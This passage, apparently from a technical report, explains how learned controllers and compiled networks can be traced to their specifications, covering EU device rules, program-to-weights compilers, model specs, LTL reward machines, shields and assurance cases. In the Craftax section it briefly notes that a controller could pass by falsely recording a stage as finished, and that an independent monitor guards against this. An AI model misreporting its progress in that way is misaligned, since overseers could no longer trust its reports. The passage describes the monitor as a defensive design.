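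The EU's medical device regulation puts closed-loop systems, in which a device's own measurements largely determine the treatment, in class III, its highest-risk class. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, assesses the device before sale. The notified body must also approve later changes that could affect safety or performance. IEC 62304 is widely accepted as the state of the art, but the Johner Institute points out that the EU has not yet harmonised the 2015 version. A maker that follows it is therefore not legally presumed to have met the regulation's requirements.

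The AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a second set of rules. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. This would include a learned insulin controller. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus package. The European Commission had proposed the package partly to postpone the high-risk duties, until August 2028 at the latest for regulated products. The Commission's *AI Act* page, updated since the amendment, still lists safety components of products as high-risk and gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. In December 2025, the Commission separately proposed applying the high-risk duties to medical devices mainly through the device rules.

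The 2024 AI Act has its own version of a change plan. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as a substantial modification if the maker planned it and the first assessment covered it. A maker could therefore describe the range of permitted exercise targets and the acceptance tests in the original application. This would satisfy only the AI Act, and the notified body might still have to approve the new target under the medical device regulation.

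## Programs and written instructions compiled into network weights

The aircraft and insulin controllers came from costs, tables and equations. Researchers have also built networks from specifications written as programs or in ordinary English. A compiler can construct the weights directly from a program, much as the numbers in the simple insulin controller's two-unit network came from the dose limit and the cost of insulin. For an English specification, developers usually train the network on examples of the behavior the specification describes.

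### Tracr

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs into transformers for testing interpretability tools, which try to work out how a network computes its answers. Researchers can check a tool's explanation of a compiled network against the source program, whereas they rarely know the right explanation for a trained network.

The programs are written in RASP, a small language for working with sequences. Some RASP operations change each item separately, and Tracr turns these into ordinary network layers. Others combine information from several positions, and Tracr turns these into attention, the part of a transformer that does the same.

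One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. List the operations and what each depends on. Here, mark every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then average the marks so far.
2. Work out which values each operation can produce.
3. Translate each operation separately into a block of weights, using a library of hand-made blocks.
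4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it needs.
5. Reserve a separate place for each value among the numbers that pass from layer to layer.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

The finished network passes 14 numbers from layer to layer at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. An engineer can trace each block of weights to an operation in the program, which nobody can do for a trained collision-avoidance network.

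Further training can destroy this link. Lindner and colleagues froze the compiled weights and trained one extra matrix to compress the numbers passed between layers. Six numbers were enough for the letter-counting program. A compressed sorting network also got almost every answer right, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The compiled network used a separate slot for each possible target position, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. An engineer who relied on the compiler's labels would have misread the compressed network. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so it could move a network even further from its source program.

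### A short program and its four weights

Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiling to linear neurons*, present a language called Cajal and prove that its compiler is correct. They knew of no earlier proof for a compiler of this kind. Cajal has true and false values, conditionals and functions. A rule for the greenhouse might be "if the evening is warm, leave the heater off, otherwise switch it on", which in Cajal is

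λx. if x then false else true

The compiler represents true as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1), and works out the program's answer for each:

| Warm evening? | Input | Heater on? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | (1, 0) | false | (0, 1) |
| false | (0, 1) | true | (1, 0) |

The two outputs become the columns of the weight matrix, so its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), so the heater stays off. Two cases are enough to determine all four weights because Cajal accepts only programs that use each variable exactly once, and Velez-Ginorio and colleagues prove that such programs compile to linear functions.

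A trained network might supply the condition, giving (0.7, 0.3) for an evening that is probably warm. The compiled rule then gives (0.3, 0.7), a blend of the two answers. An ordinary "if" would pick one branch, so small changes in the condition would almost never affect the output, and training could not improve the network that supplies the condition.

For programs with a true-or-false result, the correctness theorem guarantees that the neurons output the vector for the program's answer. It also covers programs that take their inputs from other compiled programs. It does not cover vectors such as (0.7, 0.3), which stand for neither true nor false. The proof uses real numbers and so ignores rounding, but rounding can't affect the result when the matrix and the inputs contain only zeros and ones. For compiled neurons linked to trained ones, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues argue that correctness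 has to mean learning the task well, which only experiments can show.

In one experiment, a network had to return an image unchanged if it showed a handwritten 1 and otherwise turn it into a 1. A conventional network learned to output the same 1 every time. A network with a compiled conditional and the same number of trainable weights learned the task, though it failed on one image of a 1 that looked like a 2. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues could see from the program which trained part supplied the condition, and when they checked it, they found that it had misread the digit. Correcting that value by hand produced the right image. They then fixed the fault by retraining the network with an extra penalty for misreading digits.

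### Formulas inside a trained model

*The Neural Compiler* (Sheneman, 2026) compiles mathematical formulas into fixed modules for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library. The compiler splits a formula such as n × R × T into an ordered sequence of single operations instead of turning it into a grid of weights. PyTorch carries out each multiplication as usual, and the training signal can pass through the module to trainable parts around it.

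Under Sheneman's theorem, the module gives the same output as the source formula evaluated in PyTorch's floating-point arithmetic, for every input that avoids undefined operations such as dividing by zero. PyTorch's rounding is therefore part of what the formula means, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the result may be from the exact mathematical answer.

It also reveals little about a model that is only partly compiled. Sheneman modelled a swinging pendulum by compiling the formula for gravity, with one adjustable number in it, and training a small network to supply the damping. The number should have been 9.81 but settled at 5.16, because the network had also learned part of the effect of gravity. The combined model still predicted the motion better than a purely trained one. With the whole equation compiled, the error in the number was only 0.08%. An engineer reading the partly compiled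 model would see a correct formula with a badly wrong number, but not how the network compensates for it.

### Exact in one number format and not in another

A proof about a program's weights may not hold on the hardware that runs them. *ProCerDCL* (2026) explains that deployment tools often regroup additions and multiplications to save time, which changes the rounding. Engineers can check each translation separately, but this is also difficult. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), one checker for deep-learning compilers has to approximate floating-point arithmetic to finish in a reasonable time.

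*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) shows how much the number format can matter. Sah took two existing language models and, without any training, wrote in circuits that add, subtract and multiply numbers of up to six digits. To carry a digit, the circuit must detect whether a total has reached a multiple of ten. Its threshold is half a unit below that multiple, so the result is correct as long as the error in the total is less than 0.5.

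| Format of the circuit | Largest possible error, for totals up to 81 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | Below 0.15 | Carries proved exact |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models | 1.43 | No proof, but 99.2% and 100% correct on 1,200 problems |

The circuit failed completely when Sah compressed its weights to 8 or 4 bits, as developers often do to save memory. Compressing the rest of the model did not harm the arithmetic as long as the circuit stayed in 32-bit format, although at 4 bits one model's score on a set of science questions fell from 75.5% to 65.0%. A certificate for a compiled network must therefore specify the number format as well as the program.

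*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) starts from the format instead and sizes each layer so that the calculations stay exact in the host model. But its source is itself a trained network, so engineers can trace the result back only to that network.

### Compiling an instruction by training

Many useful functions are easy to describe and hard to program. Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, use the example of sorting email. "Signature needed by EOD" should get the label "immediate", and a newsletter should get "wait". Their system builds a small network for such a task from a written instruction:

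1. Two large language models, the teachers, read the instruction and write about 2,400 examples of inputs with correct outputs. The cheaper teacher supplies two-thirds of them.
2. An existing fast compiler predicts a first version of an adapter, a small set of extra weights for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It also writes a prompt template.
3. The system trains the adapter on the examples for 100 steps and leaves the language model itself unchanged.
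4. It packages the adapter with the template, the original instruction and details of the language model it needs.

The finished function runs without the teachers. On a set of difficult tasks, it answered correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for the fast compiler alone, but compilation took 50.9 seconds instead of 3.5. The accuracy comparison favors the new method because Deng and colleagues used only tasks on which the fast compiler had never matched the reference answer exactly.

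The language model GPT-5.5 judged which answers were correct and agreed with the human labels in 97.7% of 128 test cases. GPT-5.5 was also one of the teachers, so if it misreads an instruction, it could teach the mistake and then accept it as correct, unless the reference answer exposes the error.

Keeping the instruction with the adapter helps traceability, but the package leaves out the examples, which influenced the weights more directly. With the same instructions, accuracy on the development tasks was 74.6% when the cheaper teacher wrote all the examples and 85.1% when both teachers contributed. An auditor who wants to know why the function ignored an urgent email would need to see the examples too.

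### Easy to rebuild, hard to check

A user who wants newsletters from the tax office labelled "immediate" can add a sentence to the instruction and have a new function about a minute later. Rebuilding the VCAS networks, by contrast, took eleven days of training on one workstation.

Before training anything, however, engineers could list every state in which the aircraft table's advice should change. The email instruction has no such list. It does not specify whether "Signature needed by Friday" should be labeled "immediate" if it arrives on a Wednesday, and two sensible people could disagree. If the old function labels it "immediate" and the new one labels it "wait", nobody can tell which function has the translation error, and the instruction itself may be incomplete.

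The edit can also change how unrelated emails are handled. When an instruction changes, the teachers normally produce new examples, so the new adapter learns from different data as well as a different instruction. This adds to the churn that retraining can cause even on fixed data.

The user can run both functions on a thousand old emails and read the ones whose labels changed. They can also keep a collection of emails with labels that people have agreed on, and require every new version to reproduce those labels. That collection is then the part of the specification with an exact meaning, though it covers only the emails in it.

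Deng and colleagues advise developers who need guaranteed correctness to validate the outputs or keep ordinary code in control. In one demonstration, a compiled function translates commands such as "jump twice, then dance" into a small action language, and ordinary code checks the result before a 3D character performs it. The function produced the right structure for 43 of 44 commands. The check can reject an action that doesn't exist, but it will accept a valid program that makes the character jump three times instead of twice.

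### A declared task turned into a readable program

*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by having users declare tasks in a small formal language. Craftax is a survival game in which a player gathers resources, fights and descends through nine floors. AI coding agents wrote a program to play it, then divided the program into a fixed part, which handles functions such as maps, navigation and crafting, and a list of 149 rules for choosing what to do next.

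A goal compiler, itself an ordinary Python program, writes new rules for each task. One task is to reach floor 1, return to floor 0, collect six coal and keep at least two of them from then on, and finally reach floor 2. The compiler first translates this into a table, where −1 marks a stage for collecting:

| Stage | Target floor | Coal to collect | Coal to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
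| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

It then writes a rule for carrying out the stages, such as travelling up when the target floor is above the current one, and inserts it below the rules for survival. A separate filter blocks any action that would spend the last two coal. The controller runs without a neural network or any calls to a language model.

The table is an exact translation of the task, but the strategy is not, because coding agents developed the part of the compiler that writes the strategy by trying versions on 16 short tasks. Gallego repeated this development five times and tested the resulting compilers on 48 new tasks. On average, they completed 71.3% of these tasks, compared with 36.2% for the original rules with only the filter added. They still completed 67.2% of the tasks with seven or eight stages, though they had been developed on tasks with at most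 four.

An independent monitor judges the controller's success from the true state of the game, not from the controller's own record of its progress, so a controller can't pass by wrongly recording a stage as finished. No version with the filter broke a reserve rule, while the original program broke one 164 times. The filter accounts for that result, and people can trace it to the words "keep at least two". The evidence for task completion is still only statistical, and more than a quarter of attempts failed.

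Editing is also much clearer than with the email function. Changing the reserve from two coal to three changes one number in the table, and a programmer can compare the old and new rules line by line. The monitor will then check the new controller against the new number. But the monitor needs access to the true state, which is available in a simulator but not in an insulin pump.

### Rebuilding from a description

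*Credo* (Lu, Crotty and Çetintemel, 2026) tests how much a written description of a program's behaviour leaves out by rebuilding the program from the description alone. The programs are "harnesses", which decide which language models to call, what information to give them and which answers to accept. Credo uses a language model to describe a harness as a set of steps, measured quantities, decision rules and prompt templates. A compiler, also based on a language model, then writes a new harness from that description.

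Lu and colleagues ran the original and rebuilt harnesses on the same 100 questions in each of four subjects, and averaged the results over nine rebuilds:

| Subject | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rebuilt | Change in cost per question (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 29.3% | 30.4% | 0.000 |
| Law | 67.3% | 66.7% | −0.007 |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 60.8% | +0.013 |
| Mixed reasoning | 71.0% | 71.7% | −0.011 |

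A capable compiler might ignore the description and write a different harness that happens to be equally accurate, so the evaluation compared costs. Similar costs make this less likely, since a different method would probably use the models differently.

As with retrained networks, two harnesses with similar accuracy can disagree on many questions. If each answers 67 of 100 questions correctly, they could differ on as many as 66, with each getting 33 right that the other gets wrong. Lu and colleagues call their test an empirical check and acknowledge that it does not show that the two programs are equivalent. Comparing the answers question by question would make the test much stronger. Engineers could similarly rebuild a controller from its written requirements and compare the two versions' actions in each state. A large difference would reveal something missing from the requirements. A small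 difference would be weaker evidence that the requirements are complete, because the compiler may have filled the gaps with sensible guesses.

### Behaviour documents for AI assistants

Some AI companies publish long documents describing how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. The change leaves fewer statements that a tester can check with a yes or no.

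OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to train on such a text. A model receives a user's request and the relevant rules, and reasons about the rules before answering. A second model, which also sees the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones. They then train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the request, so that it learns to recall and apply them itself. In a further round of reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the rules supplies the reward. The process resembles Compile by Training, with a much longer instruction and a much larger network.

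*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' specifications, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used the developers' own models as judges, so some models fell short even when judged by other models from the same developer. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used requests that force a choice between two values, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Twelve leading models differed sharply on more than 70,000 of these requests. On those, OpenAI's models broke their own specification much more often, and the models that served as judges often disagreed about what counted as a violation. The models in both studies are now old, but vague rules are hard to judge whichever model is used.

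Editing the document therefore changes behaviour only indirectly. The models that write and grade the training examples have to interpret a new sentence, and it changes the weights only if it changes the examples or the grades. The assistant also learns from other sources, including the large body of text it first trained on. If OpenAI deletes a rule about style, for example, the next model may keep the old style because it was trained on millions of answers written that way. To find out what an edit did, developers have to give the old and new models the same requests, and people have to decide which differences they wanted.

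## Controllers trained by trial and error from formal goals

A cost model like the one behind ACAS X requires engineers to write down how the world responds to each action. When they can't, they often use reinforcement learning. They may still be able to state exactly what the controller should achieve, for example that a robot boat should reach the dock and never hit anything. Researchers write such goals as logical formulas, and a program turns the formulas into rewards. The learning program, or agent, then learns by trial and error how to earn them. The formula is the specification, but the controller also depends on what happened to the agent during training.

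### From a sentence to a reward

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not" (¬):

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step |
| F a | a is true eventually |
| G a | a is always true |
| a U b | a stays true until b becomes true, which it eventually does |

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard test problems. Balancing a pole is "G up", and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is "F G up". The boat's goal is "F dock and G ¬hit", which forbids collisions even after the boat has docked. If the mission ends at the dock, "¬hit U dock" is enough, provided that "dock" means arriving without a collision.

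A program can translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of progress towards the goal. Adding a reward to each of its transitions gives a reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe in detail. The boat's machine has three states:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | nothing relevant | Under way | 0 |
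| Under way | the boat docks without a collision | Docked | 1 |
| Under way | the boat hits something | Crashed | 0 |

The mission ends in "Docked" or "Crashed". A run earns a reward of 1 if it meets the goal and 0 otherwise, so the average reward equals the probability of meeting the goal. If the boat docks safely in 94 of 100 runs, the average is 0.94.

The reward machine also needs a labelling function, which is code that reports when "dock" or "hit" is true. If the boat's bump sensor misses light contacts, the machine rewards runs in which the boat scraped a wall. This is a model error, like the assumption about the wheels in the Warsaw accident.

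Some goals require the controller to remember what it has done. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office with the coffee and nothing for reaching it without. A state machine, called a reward machine, tracks whether the robot has the coffee, and the robot learns what to do for each combination of location and machine state. With 100 locations and two states (with and without coffee), there are 200 combinations.

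### Where experience enters

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that each state records both the boat's situation and its progress.
3. Attach rewards to the transitions.
4. Run a standard learning algorithm.

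Engineers can trace the first three steps in both directions. The trace is weaker at the fourth step because the goal determines the reward, but the agent learns the controller from experience.

Q-learning, a common choice for the last step, keeps a score for every action in every state and updates it after each try:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, V(s′) is the best score available in the next state (zero once the mission is over), and α sets how far the score moves. If α is 1/N on the Nth try, the score of an action that ends the mission is its average reward so far.

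Suppose the boat can reach the dock through a rocky channel, which works 90% of the time, or by a detour, which works 99% of the time. For simplicity, each route counts as one action. The agent tries the channel ten times and gets through every time, which has a 35% chance of happening. It tries the detour 100 times and fails once. The scores are now 1.00 for the channel and 0.99 for the detour, so the agent chooses the channel.

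Ten lucky trips led to this choice, and only a record of the training runs would show them. An engineer would find nothing wrong with the formula, the automaton or the rewards. The designers of ACAS X could correct a wrong probability in their model, but here the 90% isn't written down anywhere. More practice would probably correct the score, since 100 trips through the channel without a failure would happen only about once in 38,000 attempts. The reinforcement-learned insulin module has the same weakness, with simulated patients in place of the channel.

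### When discounting changes the goal

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the agent has to wait for it. A reward of 1 after k steps is then worth γᵏ. Discounting makes learning converge, but it can also change which policy is best. Suppose the channel takes 10 steps and the detour takes 30:

| Route | Chance of success | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.999 |
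|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 90% | 0.90 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.814 | 0.891 |
| Detour | 99% | 0.99 × 0.99³⁰ = 0.732 | 0.961 |

With γ = 0.99, even a perfectly trained agent takes the channel and fails ten times as often as it needs to. The error comes from translating the formula into a reward, so more training won't fix it.

Here any discount factor γ above about 0.9953 gives the right answer. If the detour took 300 steps, γ would have to be above about 0.9997. Alur and colleagues proved that for a goal like "eventually reach the dock", every discounted reward machine has some environment in which the highest-scoring policy reaches the dock less often than another policy would. Several methods work if γ is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the transition probabilities, which the designers don't know.

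Averaging the reward over unlimited time removes this bias. Alur and colleagues showed that such averages can represent "reach" and "never" goals exactly, but left open whether they can represent every LTL goal. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proved that they can, as long as the reward machine has memory. For example, a car may have to visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that visits once and a car that never visits earn the same long-run average. A machine that records whether the car has made no visits, one or several can distinguish the two.

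### Goals without a deadline

Even with an exact reward, engineers need to know how much training is enough. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee would let them calculate a number of trials after which the policy is very likely to be close to the best possible. Such guarantees exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can provide one for safety goals in general, such as "never hit anything". Yang and colleagues proved more broadly that an LTL goal has such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run has met it.

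The argument uses two worlds. In each, the agent stands in a room with two buttons, and its goal is to reach the dock eventually. In world A, each press of button 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of opening a door to the dock, and each press of button 2 has the same chance of opening a trapdoor. Otherwise, a press does nothing. In world B, the buttons are swapped. An agent that keeps pressing the right button is certain to succeed eventually, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button is certain to fail.

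An agent that practises for 10,000 presses has a 99% chance of seeing nothing happen. It then has no information about which world it is in and can only guess. If p is the chance that a press does something and δ is the accepted chance of learning a bad policy, the number of practice presses must be at least

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, that is 1.6 million presses if p is one in a million, and 1.6 billion if p is one in a billion. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of presses chosen in advance is always enough. Yang and colleagues constructed similar pairs of worlds for every LTL goal without a fixed deadline. They also ran existing algorithms in worlds with p between one in ten and one in a thousand, and the practice needed rose steeply as p fell.

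A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has only 100 presses to reach the dock, even the right button works at most 0.01% of the time, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. "Hit nothing for the next 100 steps" is learnable for the same reason. Many real tasks have a natural limit, such as a battery that runs out. The early ACAS X table also covered only the next 40 seconds. But the guarantee covers only what happens before the deadline, and a longer deadline generally requires more practice.

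Engineers can also supply knowledge about the world. If they know that every possible transition has a probability of at least one in a thousand, the minimum number of presses in the button example falls to about 1,600. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier methods whose guarantees depend on knowing either a minimum transition probability or which transitions are possible. This knowledge becomes part of the specification, and if it is wrong, the guarantee fails because of a model error.

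Controllers computed from a model can also fail if their goals have no deadline. Alur and colleagues give an example in which an arbitrarily small change in a probability completely changes the best policy. An action that is always safe in the real world has a tiny chance of failing each time in a slightly wrong model, and over unlimited time that failure becomes certain. The best policy for the model therefore avoids the action, and that policy always fails in the real world.

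### Guarantees in the limit

Since a guarantee after a fixed number of trials is impossible for these goals, researchers have looked for algorithms that find the best policy if they run forever. Le and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for LTL goals in general. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents one that works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, runs as many simulations as that assumption requires, and computes a policy. In the button example, the assumption becomes true at stage 20, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

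Palasamudram and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. When this happens depends on the smallest probability and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. The user knows neither, so they can't tell whether the algorithm has reached that point.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that ordinary Q-learning without a discount converges as long as the agent can't wander forever without finishing. In other environments, each region where the agent could wander forever must first be merged into a single state. On standard benchmarks, a variant of their algorithm needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves convergence for general LTL goals, but only with suitable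 settings and finite sets of states and actions.

Chang and Bansal think a guarantee in the limit is close to the best anyone can hope for. It helps engineers choose an algorithm, but it doesn't apply to a controller whose training stopped after a week. For that controller, engineers need to test or verify the finished policy, or restrict what it can do.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute it from a safety formula and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves. They find every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, and the shield forbids actions that could lead out of those states. If a car is heading for a cliff, for example, the shield has to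 brake while the car can still stop before the edge.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Both approaches work regardless of how the agent learns. Engineers can compile the shield from the specification without any training, so the shield remains traceable to the specification even though the learned policy does not.

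Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a tool that computes shields from probabilities. The risk of an action is the chance of an accident if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (lowest possible risk from s′)

Suppose the boat is near some rocks. If it drifts towards them, even the safest steering leaves an 80% chance of a collision. If it stays clear, the chance is 1%.

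| Action | Chance of drifting | Risk | Allowed at a 5% limit | Allowed at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10% | 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 8.9% | no | no |
| Slow turn | 2% | 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.6% | yes | no |
| Stop | 1% | 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.8% | yes | yes |

An engineer can trace each blocked action to the formula, the limit and the probabilities in the model. TempestPy stores the risk values, so the engineer can tighten the limit from 5% to 2% and recompile the shield without recalculating them. The new shield restricts the policy immediately, though the policy may need retraining to work well with fewer actions.

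A 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so more than 5% of missions can end in a collision. If the agent took 20 actions that each had a 4% chance of causing an immediate collision, the shield would allow all of them, and the chance of at least one collision would be 56%. In states where every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows the least risky one. A designer who wants to limit the risk over a whole mission therefore needs a much lower limit, or a separate calculation for the mission.

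The shield's reliability also depends on the accuracy of its model. If the boat actually drifts towards the rocks in 20% of slow turns, the true risk of that action is nearly 17%, and the shield still allows it. The user also has to write a function that converts sensor readings into model states, and a mistake there makes the shield look up the wrong state. TempestPy can reduce the dependence on exact probabilities by treating uncertain events as moves by an opponent. This more cautious approach will usually block a larger number of useful actions.

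Pranger and Könighofer say the main remaining obstacle is building the model, which takes considerable effort and expertise. Computing the risks can also be slow, although it happens only once, before training. The model can leave out details that don't affect safety, but it still grows quickly. A harbour with 100 × 100 positions and eight headings gives 80,000 states for one boat and 6.4 billion for two. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the problem into smaller linked models and computes their shields in parallel.

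If engineers can't write a model of the system, they can build a shield from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of samples to propose a larger safe region and a separate set to certify it, and the system adopts the new region only if it passes. Using separate samples prevents the method from certifying a region based on chance patterns in the data that suggested it. However, because certification relies on samples, the trace from the safety formula to the shield is statistical.

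### Certificates checked during operation

A barrier certificate, a function described in the earlier section on repair, can also limit what a learned controller does. Developers often train the certificate as a second neural network and then try to prove it valid in every state. The proof takes much more computation as the number of quantities describing the system grows. A grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion points to check, while a single path through those states might need only about 100.

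Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the certificate while the system runs, and only for states it could reach soon. Suppose the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle needs 3 seconds to stop. The monitor then has 0.1 seconds to check all the states the vehicle could reach in the next 3.2 seconds. If the check fails, the system still has time to switch to a backup controller.

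Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a satellite rendezvous task, where it detected violations with little extra computation. Their monitor works without access to the controller's network, but it needs a correct definition of the unsafe states and reliable limits on how the system can move. The system also needs a backup controller that works from wherever the warning occurs.

### An assurance case for a wheeled vehicle

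Where neither a shield nor a certificate is available, the safety argument depends mainly on tests. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method for organising this evidence. It adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building assurance cases for machine learning, to controllers that learn by trial and error. EASA's latest proposals appear to set separate verification objectives for such controllers.

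Imrie and colleagues use a simulated delivery vehicle as their example. It has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending too long in eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. Its network receives 48 distance readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The vehicle has enough energy for 250 time steps.

| Stage | Work on the vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Study the hazards and write three safety requirements |
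| 2. Safety requirements | Translate them for the controller (unchanged here, because it controls the whole vehicle) |
| 3. Data management | Choose the simulator and write plans for training, internal tests and independent verification |
| 4. Model learning | Design the reward, train the network and run the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | A separate team runs its own tests and a model checker |
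| 6. Deployment | Test the controller within the complete system and log its errors |

The development team doesn't see the verification plan, so it can't train the vehicle to pass those particular tests. The results were:

| | Required | Internal tests (1,000) | Random verification tests (500) | Tests starting near the obstacle (250) | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
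| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle passed the general tests but missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage to revise the plans. The vehicle never reached deployment, so the example shows that the method can reveal a problem but does not provide a completed assurance case.

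Even the passing results are weaker than they look. With 60.8% success in 500 tests, the true rate could be as low as about 57% (at 95% confidence). If the true rate is 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 tests to show that it is above 60%. The requirement also limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the tests report an average, which can't show that every mission stayed within the limit. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5.

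The model checker adds less assurance than its name suggests. Its results are also statistical, because the verification team estimated its transition probabilities from 5,000 simulated missions. Its states include the vehicle's status, remaining energy and distances to hazards, but not its direction of travel. A vehicle driving towards the obstacle can therefore be in the same state as one driving away from it at the same distance.

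Only the designers' judgement links the reward to the requirements. The vehicle earns reward for getting closer to the goal, loses 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone, and loses 10 for a collision. None of these numbers corresponds to the 20-step limit. If the limit changed to ten steps, the team could not calculate the right penalty from it and would have to try a value, retrain and test again. A reward machine that counted steps in unsafe zones could represent the limit directly, although the agent would still have to learn to respect it.

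The paper's formulas also appear to contain misprints. The codes for reaching the goal and for a collision are swapped in the two properties that use them. The reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would give the vehicle 10 points for crashing. The software probably doesn't contain these errors, since a vehicle rewarded for crashing should crash far more often. But they show why a readable specification is useful. A reviewer can find a wrong sign in a formula in minutes, whereas in a trained network it would appear only as strange behaviour.

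### Editing the goal and training again

When a vehicle fails its tests, engineers may want to edit its goal instead of adjusting the penalties. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which does this automatically. It splits a task into legs, trains a policy for each, and looks for legs that succeed less often than the user requires. It then tries up to four kinds of edit:

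1. Shrink the target area, or enlarge the area to avoid.
2. Add a waypoint.
3. Remove starting points from which the agent tends to fail.
4. Add an alternative route.

In one example, a robot must reach a region in the middle of a nine-room building and then continue to its goal. Part of the middle region is a trap it can't escape. Under the original specification, entering the trap completes the first leg. AutoSpec finds that runs starting in the trap fail, excludes the trap from the region the robot must reach, and retrains the robot.

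Ambadkar and colleagues proved that any run that satisfies the edited goal also satisfies the original. Engineers can therefore keep a safety argument that assumes the original goal has been met, though they still have to measure how often the new policy meets it. They can also read the edited regions to see what changed, which is much harder with retrained weights.

AutoSpec can only make a goal stricter, so it can't correct a requirement that forbids something the robot needs to do. It also isn't designed to forbid a harmful shortcut that helps the robot succeed. Because AutoSpec chooses its edits from sampled runs, a trap that the robot never entered during those runs will probably stay in the goal.

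## Extracting readable rules from a trained controller

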